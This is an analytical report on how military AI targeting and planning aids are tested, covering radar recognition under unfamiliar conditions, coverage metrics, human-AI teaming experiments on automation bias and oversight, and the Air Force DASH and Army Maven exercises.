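Suppose an aid has succeeded in all 40 of its simulator trials, and the analyst counts each as half a live trial, for a total of 20 live successes. If the analyst started with no view about the aid's reliability (a uniform prior), eight more successes in live trials would raise the probability that it is at least 90 percent reliable to 95 percent. But if the simulator is so unrealistic that its trials should get no credit, the eight live successes alone support a probability of only 61 percent. The main risk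 is that the conclusion depends on a weight that someone chose. Analysts should show how the conclusion changes under other weights, including zero.

**Live, virtual and constructive testing** combines real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. A crew in a real tank could drive across a range while simulated enemy vehicles appear on its sensor display. At the same time, a second crew could fight beside it from a simulator while a computer moves the rest of the enemy battalion. Like a pure simulation, such a test can include threats that testers don't own or can't safely stage.

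The main risk lies where the real and simulated parts meet. A recognition model may find or miss simulated tanks because of how the software draws them, and neither result would apply to real tanks. Testers can check for this by running some of the same scenes fully live. According to the guidebook, when accurate tests contradict the large, cheap ones, the cause is usually a flaw in the models or assumptions behind the cheap tests, which testers should fix before running those tests again.

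### Measured losses in unfamiliar conditions

Some of the most detailed public measurements come from synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists the conditions that target recognition software for these images has to handle, including changes in a target's pose, partial concealment, new sensors and jamming.

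*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) tests how well models recognize vehicles in radar images. A drone collected the images, which cover 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Researchers trained ten models under some conditions and tested them under others. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that SARATR-X, a model pretrained on radar images, identified correctly, along with the best result for any of the ten models. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 percent of the time.

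| What differed between training and test | SARATR-X | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of the images) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Angle at which the radar looked down | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Scene (from open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 19.5% | 33.6% |

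The random split had more than three times as many training images as the scene test, which could explain part of the difference but probably not most of it. In another test with familiar conditions, SARATR-X scored 85.2 percent, even though it had fewer training images than in the scene test and 50 vehicle types to tell apart.

In Shaya's tests, a general image-recognition network scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from its training scenes but only 22.8 percent in new scenes. To find the cause, Shaya hid parts of the same images. With the vehicle blacked out, the network still identified it 63.3 percent of the time in familiar scenes, so it must have learned to recognize the ground around each vehicle. With the background hidden instead, its score in new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. But this recovered only 8 points of the 74-point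 loss. Trees and buildings that block or distort the radar echo may account for some of the rest.

Shaya also measured the effect of the viewing angle, giving every network the same number of training images. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. But even with a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from 37 to 73 percent, and it was worst for the steepest view. Evenly spaced test angles would therefore give testers too little data where performance changes fastest.

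Shaya also found that adding training images of some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on others. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network identified 22.4 percent of vehicles when it had no training images of any type at the test angle. When it had such images for most types but not for a few, its accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 percent, because it mistook most of them for the types with images at that angle. An update that adds images of common vehicles could therefore raise the average score while making a rare and dangerous vehicle harder to recognize.

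In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues from European research institutes and defense companies tested detectors trained on civilian images. They ran the detectors on 3,316 frames of footage from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The frames showed people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks, some partly hidden by trees or rain.

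The best detector had an average precision of 29.3 percent. Average precision combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and here a detection counted only if the model's box overlapped enough with the correct box. This made some results look worse than they would be for a gunner. For example, a box that left out a tank's barrel could count as a miss even though the model had found the tank.

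All the aerial footage in the study came from France and all the ground-level footage from Norway, so nobody can separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the location and its weather. A factorial design would have included both viewpoints at both sites. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that training on military images is still crucial. That is plausible, but they did not test a model trained that way, so the study doesn't show how much it would help.

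Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, a system the US military uses to find targets in imagery, identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers, and that its rate fell below 30 percent in snow. The test's design does not appear to be public, and these older figures may not reflect how well the current version performs.

### Measuring how well data cover the environment

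Coverage metrics try to warn testers of such losses before they occur. The autonomy guidebook uses "coverage" for the range of conditions and combinations in which testers understand the system. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives two exact definitions. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all valid pairs of settings (or groups of three or more) that appear in a dataset. Set-difference coverage compares two datasets:

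pairs found in use but not in training / all pairs found in use.

A result of 0 means that the training data contain every pair the system meets in use, and 1 means they contain none.

Suppose an aid's training images come from the conditions of tests 1 to 3 in the pairwise table. Those tests contain 9 of the 12 pairs, so coverage is 75 percent. The aid's next mission is at night against parked vehicles, some with nets and some without. Three of that mission's five pairs are new to the aid: night with nets, night with parked vehicles, and nets with parked vehicles. The set-difference coverage is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, and the 75 percent overall coverage does not guarantee that the aid is ready for this mission.

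There is some evidence that these metrics predict performance. *SERC's Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), from a US systems engineering research center, describes a model trained to detect aircraft on about 22,000 images of Southern California. Its performance dropped significantly on about 10,000 images of Northern California. Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained on the northern images had no such drop in the south. The northern images contained 10 percent more of the southern pairs than vice versa. The variety of the images may therefore have mattered more than their number, though this is a single case. In a related experiment, engineers improved a model more by adding images that filled gaps in coverage than by adding the same number at random.

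The basic metrics record only whether a pair is present, so a single image of a netted vehicle at night counts as much as a thousand. Counting how often each pair occurs may not fix this weakness. In a pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not always correct the effect.

The metrics also account only for recorded factors. In the random split of ATRNet-STAR, every type of scene, viewing angle and radar band appears in both the training and the test images, so coverage looks good. But a network can identify most of the vehicles from the ground around them, and the metrics do not detect this.

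Another approach is to let software flag unfamiliar inputs without a list of factors. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this with models that classify radar images and concluded that its method is not a good guide to which data a model will fail on. The method flagged most images in one dataset as outliers, although the models classified them accurately. It flagged fewer in a second dataset, on which the models did worse. A crew relying on a warning light based on this method could ignore an aid that was working or trust one that was failing.

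### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Every coverage metric needs a definition of the environment to cover. Companies that build self-driving cars use an operational design domain, a statement of the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the car. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes that testers of military AI agents similarly start by specifying the agent's role and the limits of its mission and behavior. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core US documents for buying software are less specific about operating limits, and that guidance from the Pentagon's AI office fills the gap.

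Lanus and Freeman point out that testers need a bounded environment to explain how a system performs, but a main reason to use AI is that it may cope with conditions nobody planned for. Tight limits on the environment therefore make the test results more reliable but the system less useful.

An enemy can also change how common each condition is. Suppose a targeting aid misses every vehicle that moves at night under camouflage netting but finds 98 percent of all others. If such vehicles make up 2 percent of the test, the aid finds 96 percent overall. If an enemy discovers the weakness and moves half its vehicles this way, the detection rate falls to 49 percent. A single average is therefore a poor summary of how a weapon or targeting aid performs. Testers should also report the worst conditions they found and how easily an enemy could create them.

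In adversarial testing, a team or another AI plays the enemy and searches for ways to make the system fail. The guidebook warns that the assumptions about the enemy's behavior may be wrong. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is robust, because the searchers may have missed something.

Porter and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly an enemy can find a way to exploit the system and how quickly the developers can counter it. If an enemy needs two weeks to invent a new decoy, and the developers need three months to collect images of it, retrain the model and test it again, the aid will operate in untested conditions for most of a long war.

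## Controlled experiments with operators

Testers can measure how much an aid helps its operators by running a controlled experiment. They give operators comparable cases with and without the aid, assigned at random, and compare the results.

### People alone, AI alone, and people with AI

The most informative design has three arms: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that applied this design to several tasks, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI each time. Two of the tasks came out very differently:

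| Share of answers that were right | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points for reviews and 9 points for birds, so it would have looked like a success in both tasks if the experimenters had only compared people with and without it. Because they also tested the AI alone, they could see that people using it for reviews were 4 points less accurate than the AI by itself. Without the people-alone arm, they would have seen that loss but not how much the AI had helped.

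The AI-alone arm is usually the cheapest because testers can run the software on recorded cases. But a tank aid that only marks objects makes no decisions, so testers need a rule, such as a confidence threshold, for turning its marks into decisions.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a comparison with people alone can serve important purposes where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The AI-alone arm is still useful in these cases because it shows what the operator adds, which a commander who counts on the operator to catch mistakes needs to know.

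Testers can save money by having each crew work both with and without the aid, on different but equally hard cases. However, the order can affect the results. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help. A crew that uses a flawed aid in the morning may therefore do unusually badly without it in the afternoon, which would make the aid look better than it is. To check for this, testers can have half the crews start without the aid. If the order matters, they can compare only the first sessions.

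### What the three-arm experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, a small loss.

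The combination of person and AI beat either alone by 0.46 where people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how a tank crew would use ATLAS.

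The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options, such as deciding whether a vehicle is a friend or an enemy. They gained 0.19 on open-ended tasks, such as writing a text, although chance could explain that gain. This is a weak reason to expect planning aids to help more than recognition aids, since only about a tenth of the results came from open-ended tasks.

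Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor predictor for any particular military system. The experiments also used AI models that are now old. Newer models are more often better than the people they assist, and the human-AI combinations lost the most in those cases.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, asked companies for a system that can test people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the office is running the programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They want a set of government benchmarks and an "evaluation harness", which is software that puts any company's AI through the same tests. The harness has to work on classified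 networks, simulate failing communications and carry out automated attacks on the AI. It also has to let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance in each case.

Michael Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes the announcement as requiring tests of whether teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The average combination in the meta-analysis would fail this demanding standard, although it would easily pass a comparison with people alone. Applying the standard also takes a lot of operator time, because a harness can automate only the AI-alone arm. The human-alone and team arms need operators, and the team arm needs them again whenever the model changes substantially.

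Companies had until March 24 to respond. No contract award or test result appears to be public as of early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has built the harness.

### Why an operator's presence is not oversight

Suppose an aid classifies 1,000 objects as friend or enemy and gets 100 of them wrong. Operators A and B each review all its answers and override 5 percent of the right ones. Operator A corrects 60 percent of the errors, and operator B corrects 40 percent. Operator C approves all the answers without reviewing them.

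| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers wrongly overridden | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Total wrong | 85 (8.5%) | 105 (10.5%) | 100 (10%) |

Operator B was present, paid attention and had the authority to overrule the software, yet the operator and the AI together did worse than the AI alone. All three operators would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every decision, so compliance with the rule does not measure oversight.

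If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *w* the share of right answers that the operator wrongly overrides, the team's error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

The operator improves on the AI only if *c* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*)/*e*. In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 45 percent. If the developers halve the AI's error rate to 5 percent and operator A works exactly as before, the team's error rate falls to 6.75 percent, but the AI alone would be wrong only 5 percent of the time. To improve on the AI, operator A would now need to correct more than 95 percent of its errors. This may partly explain why combinations in the meta-analysis lost most when the AI was better than the people.

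The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't. If operator B's 40 corrections include every friendly vehicle that the software marked as an enemy, and the 45 wrong overrides only delay some shots, a commander would accept the higher total number of errors. Testers should therefore report *c* and *w* separately for each type of error.

A team's overall accuracy is not enough to find *c* and *w*. In the hotel experiment, the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time and the team 31 percent. A team would get that result if it corrected 40 percent of the AI's errors and overrode 20 percent of its right answers, or if it corrected 10 percent and overrode 9 percent. The first team intervenes too often and the second notices few errors, so they need different training.

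### Measuring oversight with planted errors

Testers can measure how often operators override wrong outputs and how often they override right ones by inserting errors at known points, without telling the operators where, and recording the response to each output. The gap between the two rates indicates how well operators recognize errors. Someone who overrides a fifth of all outputs at random will correct about a fifth of the errors by luck.

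To estimate a correction rate of around 60 percent to within 10 points, testers need about 92 independent planted errors. An aid that is wrong in 2 percent of cases would make only four errors in a session of 200 cases. If testers planted many more in each session, operators would soon notice that the aid was poor and check it more carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people are more likely to follow bad advice from an aid that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. A test full of errors can therefore make oversight look better than it will be in the field. It is safer to plant errors at a realistic rate and use more operators.

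The planted errors should be ones that the software really makes, such as marking a sun-warmed rock as a vehicle. Operators must also have enough information to recognize them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, so following wrong advice doesn't count as automation bias if nobody could have known it was wrong.

Testers should deliberately include omissions as well as false alerts, because nothing on the screen prompts an operator to look for a vehicle the system has failed to mark. Most of the experiments below test wrong advice but not omissions.

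### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and the time limit was 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

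Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. But changing an answer could be the right choice, because about half the advice was right. Many participants also had good reason to accept help, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

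Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young civilians from the earlier sample who had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could have checked it against the picture, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 percent. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right during practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent. The difference in how often the groups followed wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

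Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of cases and the civilians in 45 percent. They conclude that algorithm aversion, an unwarranted reluctance to use a machine's advice, was more common than automation bias. Their counts cast doubt on this, because the 44 percent probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice that one would expect from 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions. Only about half of that advice should have contradicted a cadet's first answer.

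*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much higher reliance in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

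| | University laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust AI, and point out that the robot had told participants it could make mistakes. But the participants could not check the image again and never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was reasonable to defer to a partner that seemed more capable. The experiments give stronger evidence that people rely on an unproven aid when they are unsure than that they ignore signs that it is unreliable.

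*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of these studies with military personnel, tested a close replica of an AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. A test for automation bias alone would have missed this. Aversion can also cause harm if the rejected advice would have prevented a strike on the wrong building.

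### Workload, awareness, trust and reliance

Two crews can make the same number of errors even when one is close to exhaustion, so testers also measure **workload**. They often use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which operators rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Because operators fill it in afterwards, they may forget a short overload. Giving them a second task during the test can reveal an overload as it happens. If a gunner normally answers a radio call in two seconds but takes six while sorting through alerts, the alerts are using up most of the gunner's spare attention.

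Fatigue can change the result of a comparison. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a test of software that points operators to possible undersea threats. The cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, but detection with the cues did not get worse when participants were tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, which is a problem if a commander acts on how sure the operator sounds.

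**Situation awareness** is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In a common method, testers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. They might ask a tank crew where the nearest enemy vehicle is, which friendly unit it threatens and where it will be in a minute. Testers then compare the answers with the simulation's record to see whether crews with the aid still follow the whole battle or only the objects the aid marks. Freezing interrupts the task, so some testers ask questions while the simulation runs. Eye tracking avoids interruptions, but an operator can look at a vehicle without noticing it.

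Testers usually measure **trust** with questionnaires. In the undersea experiment, trust fell with fatigue or use while distrust stayed the same, so a single scale from distrust to trust might not show the full change. Testers usually measure **reliance** by recording the operator's answer before and after the advice. If an operator estimates a range of 2,000 meters, the aid gives 2,400 and the operator settles on 2,300, they have moved three quarters of the way to the advice. Whether that is good depends on the true range, so testers have to score reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

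Asking operators how much they trust AI is a poor substitute for recording how often they follow its advice. West Point cadets and civilians had nearly the same average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the two groups combined, attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow its advice.

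Such gaps have several causes. A questionnaire may cover AI in general, whereas an operator has to judge one alert in a few seconds. People may also not know what influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often said they did not trust a robot's moral reasoning, even when its advice matched their own thinking. Those who followed the advice gave their own reasons, but their comments can't show whether they would have decided the same way without it. Established practice can also override personal trust, as with the Patriot missile crews in 2003 whose units relied on automated settings by default.

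Much of the research with American troops measures only attitudes. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an experiment in which technical, operational and oversight considerations shaped troops' willingness to work with AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines what shapes service members' trust in AI for strategic decisions. This research can help predict whether troops will accept a system, but not how many of its errors they will catch.

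*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes assessing whether a decision aid makes the battlefield easier to understand, supports sound reasoning under uncertainty and improves decisions through feedback. These questions are closer to a commander's needs than a trust score is. Testers would still need planning problems with known flaws to tell whether a staff's reasoning had improved.

### Students, online participants and trained crews

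Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could stand in for the military in their experiment because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues' later results weaken that argument, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as similar civilians. An evaluator who used the civilian rate for the cadets would have overestimated these errors.

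The meta-analysis seems to contradict this, since the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI worked together. But the experiments it compared also differed in their tasks, software and measures, which could hide a real effect. Its result therefore does not show that students are an adequate substitute for a particular crew.

Cadets aren't experienced crews either. They took a survey, which lasted a median of 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit. Members of a vehicle crew work for hours, talk to one another, have practiced with their equipment and know that a mistake could kill them or someone else. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously. But the researchers acknowledge that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures.

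These differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. Trained crews are probably better than students at spotting errors, but they may become less careful after months with a reliable aid, which a short experiment can't show. Nobody can therefore adjust a laboratory error rate to get the rate for a real unit.

Short experiments with students are still useful for comparing displays. If most students can't tell which object an alert refers to, there is little point in testing the display with a tank crew until that is fixed. But to estimate how many errors crews will catch, testers need representative crews, sessions long enough for boredom and fatigue to set in, and the radio traffic and other duties that compete for attention. The Air Force's planning trials partly met these requirements by using serving personnel.

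### Remedies and their failures

Training is the most common proposal. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decision making, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may explain their results. They acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets differ from the civilians in many other ways, including how the academy selected them. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, after three more years of public exposure to AI than the civilians had had. A better test would assign soldiers at random to different courses and then measure how they handle planted errors, immediately and again some months later.

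**Explanations** have had mixed results. They reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel and, according to the abstract, led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. In the meta-analysis, they made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is most likely to help if the operator can check it. For example, a gunner can check "Tank, because of its outline" against the image, but can't do the same with a list of the model's internal variables. Testers should plant errors with convincing explanations, because explanations may make operators more likely to accept wrong advice as well as right advice.

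**Displayed confidence** made no significant difference in the meta-analysis either. In a related experiment at West Point, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing. The adviser was no more likely to be right in the first case, so the description gave the cadets no real information, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Responding to such descriptions is sensible only if they are true. Similarly, a confidence score that is too high in snow could mislead the crews who pay most attention to it.

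**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** should give operators their own answer to compare with it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments in which people matched faces with an AI's help and did much worse when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that using the AI only as a second opinion reduces this problem. However, Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Deciding first seems to offer little protection when people aren't confident in their answer. It also takes time, which would remove much of the benefit of an aid like ATLAS.

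Holbrook and colleagues suggest showing advice only when the operator asks for it, or requiring the operator to think before seeing it. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but a gunner under fire has less time to think.

Another option is to **divide the task** so that the software does only the parts it is clearly better at and the operator does the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues think this could work better than having both make the whole decision, but only three of their 106 experiments tested a fixed division of this kind. On average, the combinations in those three did better than either people or AI alone by 0.22, a gain that could be due to chance.

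## Exercises and field trials with military units

In an exercise or field trial, a military unit uses a system for something close to the unit's ordinary work. A real staff plans on its own networks, with incomplete information, while other tasks accumulate. In some exercises, an opposing force also tries to disrupt the plan. Laboratory experiments with operators leave out most of these conditions.

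Exercises limit experimental control. Usually no second staff does the same job without the AI aid for comparison, and a large exercise is too expensive to repeat. Evaluators also have no known correct answer to score a plan against, because nobody can prove that an untried plan would have worked.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The most detailed public figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas. Programmers, mostly from private companies, write planning software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then try the software in a simulated conflict.

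The first trial, in April 2025, tested software for deciding which actions are possible, permitted and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. Five programming teams worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a "similar but not identical" one with the new software, according to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The organizers reported that decisions took a seventh of the time and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made.

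The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing weapons for targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The reporter calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said it was only 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two figures may measure different things, but nobody has published their definitions.

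In the third trial, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and seven programming teams drew up complete courses of action for tasks such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a drifting Navy ship. The human plans took about 19 minutes each, and 48 percent were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met both criteria, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

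### Plans that looked sound but would not have worked

Some of the software's plans in the second trial did not look absurd but could not have been carried out. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example that a plan might pair a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. A battle manager can catch this only by knowing how the weapon finds its target and remembering to check the weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left the programmers no time to build in such checks, and expected later versions to do better.

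Ohlund described the error rate as comparable to that of people. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. A single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, but a battle manager in combat would have had the uncorrected version.

The reported speeds don't include the time needed to check the plans. Suppose an operator takes 90 seconds to check a plan, always recognizes a bad one and stops at the first good one. If 70 percent of the plans are valid, the operator checks 1.4 plans on average, which takes a little over two minutes including the eight seconds of computing. The staff without software needed more than five minutes per plan. On these assumptions, the aid makes the staff two or three times as fast, which would be valuable but is far less than 400 times. Checking all ten plans would take 15 minutes and eliminate almost all of the gain.

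Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 solutions during a battle, so the benefit depends on whether the software ranks a good one near the top. The published results give no figure for how often it does.

### What else could explain the DASH results

The comparison between 97 percent and 48 percent is unequal because the first figure is the best tool's score, while the second describes the human plans in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Neither figure covers people working with the software, which is how the Air Force intends to use it.

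The task also suited the software, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, which people forgot or misremembered under time pressure. Real headquarters also face unfamiliar problems, so the result is still relevant, but they can call on specialists. A staff with an electronic warfare officer might have scored well above 48 percent without AI.

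People at the company behind the best tool did much of its work before timing began. They standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to do this again whenever the data changed. The battle managers might also have done better with the cleaned-up data.

Another reason for caution is that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organizers introduced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence that the tools no longer made the kind of mistake Claude described two months after the second trial. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

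In the first trial, every crew worked without the software and then with it. By the second scenario, the battle managers knew the simulation, the kinds of problem and one another. Some of the sevenfold gain could have come from this practice, or from an easier second scenario. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times as fast, so the software probably helped, but by an unknown amount.

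The same problem arose on a larger scale in May 2026, when the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in one trial, called MASH. Captain Adam Sochia said that a single assignment had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour "a week ago", and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. But the team had also had a week of practice by then. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, describes battle managers who also served as evaluators, with the developers sitting behind them. There were more and better plans in the second week, which an Air Force researcher credited to this collaboration. That may be the reason, but the battle managers had spent a week helping to improve the tool, so they were not neutral judges of it.

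The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026. This time, software from its research laboratory measured runs with and without the companies' tools and immediately showed the results to operators and companies, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Such measurements could answer some of these objections, but as of early December 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have published the comparison.

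### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about an AI-enabled headquarters comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. Since about 2020, it has developed its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises begin with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Maven finds possible targets in imagery and passes each proposed strike through the chain of command for approval.

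*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000. Probasco's team, from Georgetown University, interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The team aimed to explain how the corps built the system, not to measure its effect, and the study does not define "performance" or describe a controlled comparison.

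The hundredfold difference is hard to interpret without a definition of performance. It could mean the number of targets processed per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the share of strikes that hit the right object. A small cell could match a large one on the first two and do worse on the third. The Iraq cell also worked during a war, against people who were trying to hide and near civilians it had to avoid hitting. Staff who check the identity and legality of targets are under less strain when the targets are practice targets on a range.

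The headcounts may not cover the same jobs. At least 21 companies took part in developing Maven, and several of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them and collecting complaints. Intelligence analysts outside the cell may have prepared some of its information. A fair comparison would have to count everyone whose work each cell needed, including contractors. Two decades of improvements in satellites and communications would also have reduced the staff somewhat, even without computer vision.

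The corps also benefits from practice and enthusiasm. Its exercises followed a 90-day development cycle, so staff and programmers could repeatedly adapt to each other. The officer in charge, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, had a rare mix of experience in artillery, AI and military contracting. Palantir, which supplied the main user interface, also sent engineers on the corps's deployments abroad, so having them in exercises was realistic for this unit. A headquarters that received the software without the engineers and the years of rehearsal could do much worse.

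The claim may still be true. Maven replaces a process in which people copied information between systems by hand, and this alone could plausibly free many staff. But the evidence for any particular ratio is weaker than the evidence that a practiced unit with close technical support needs far fewer people.

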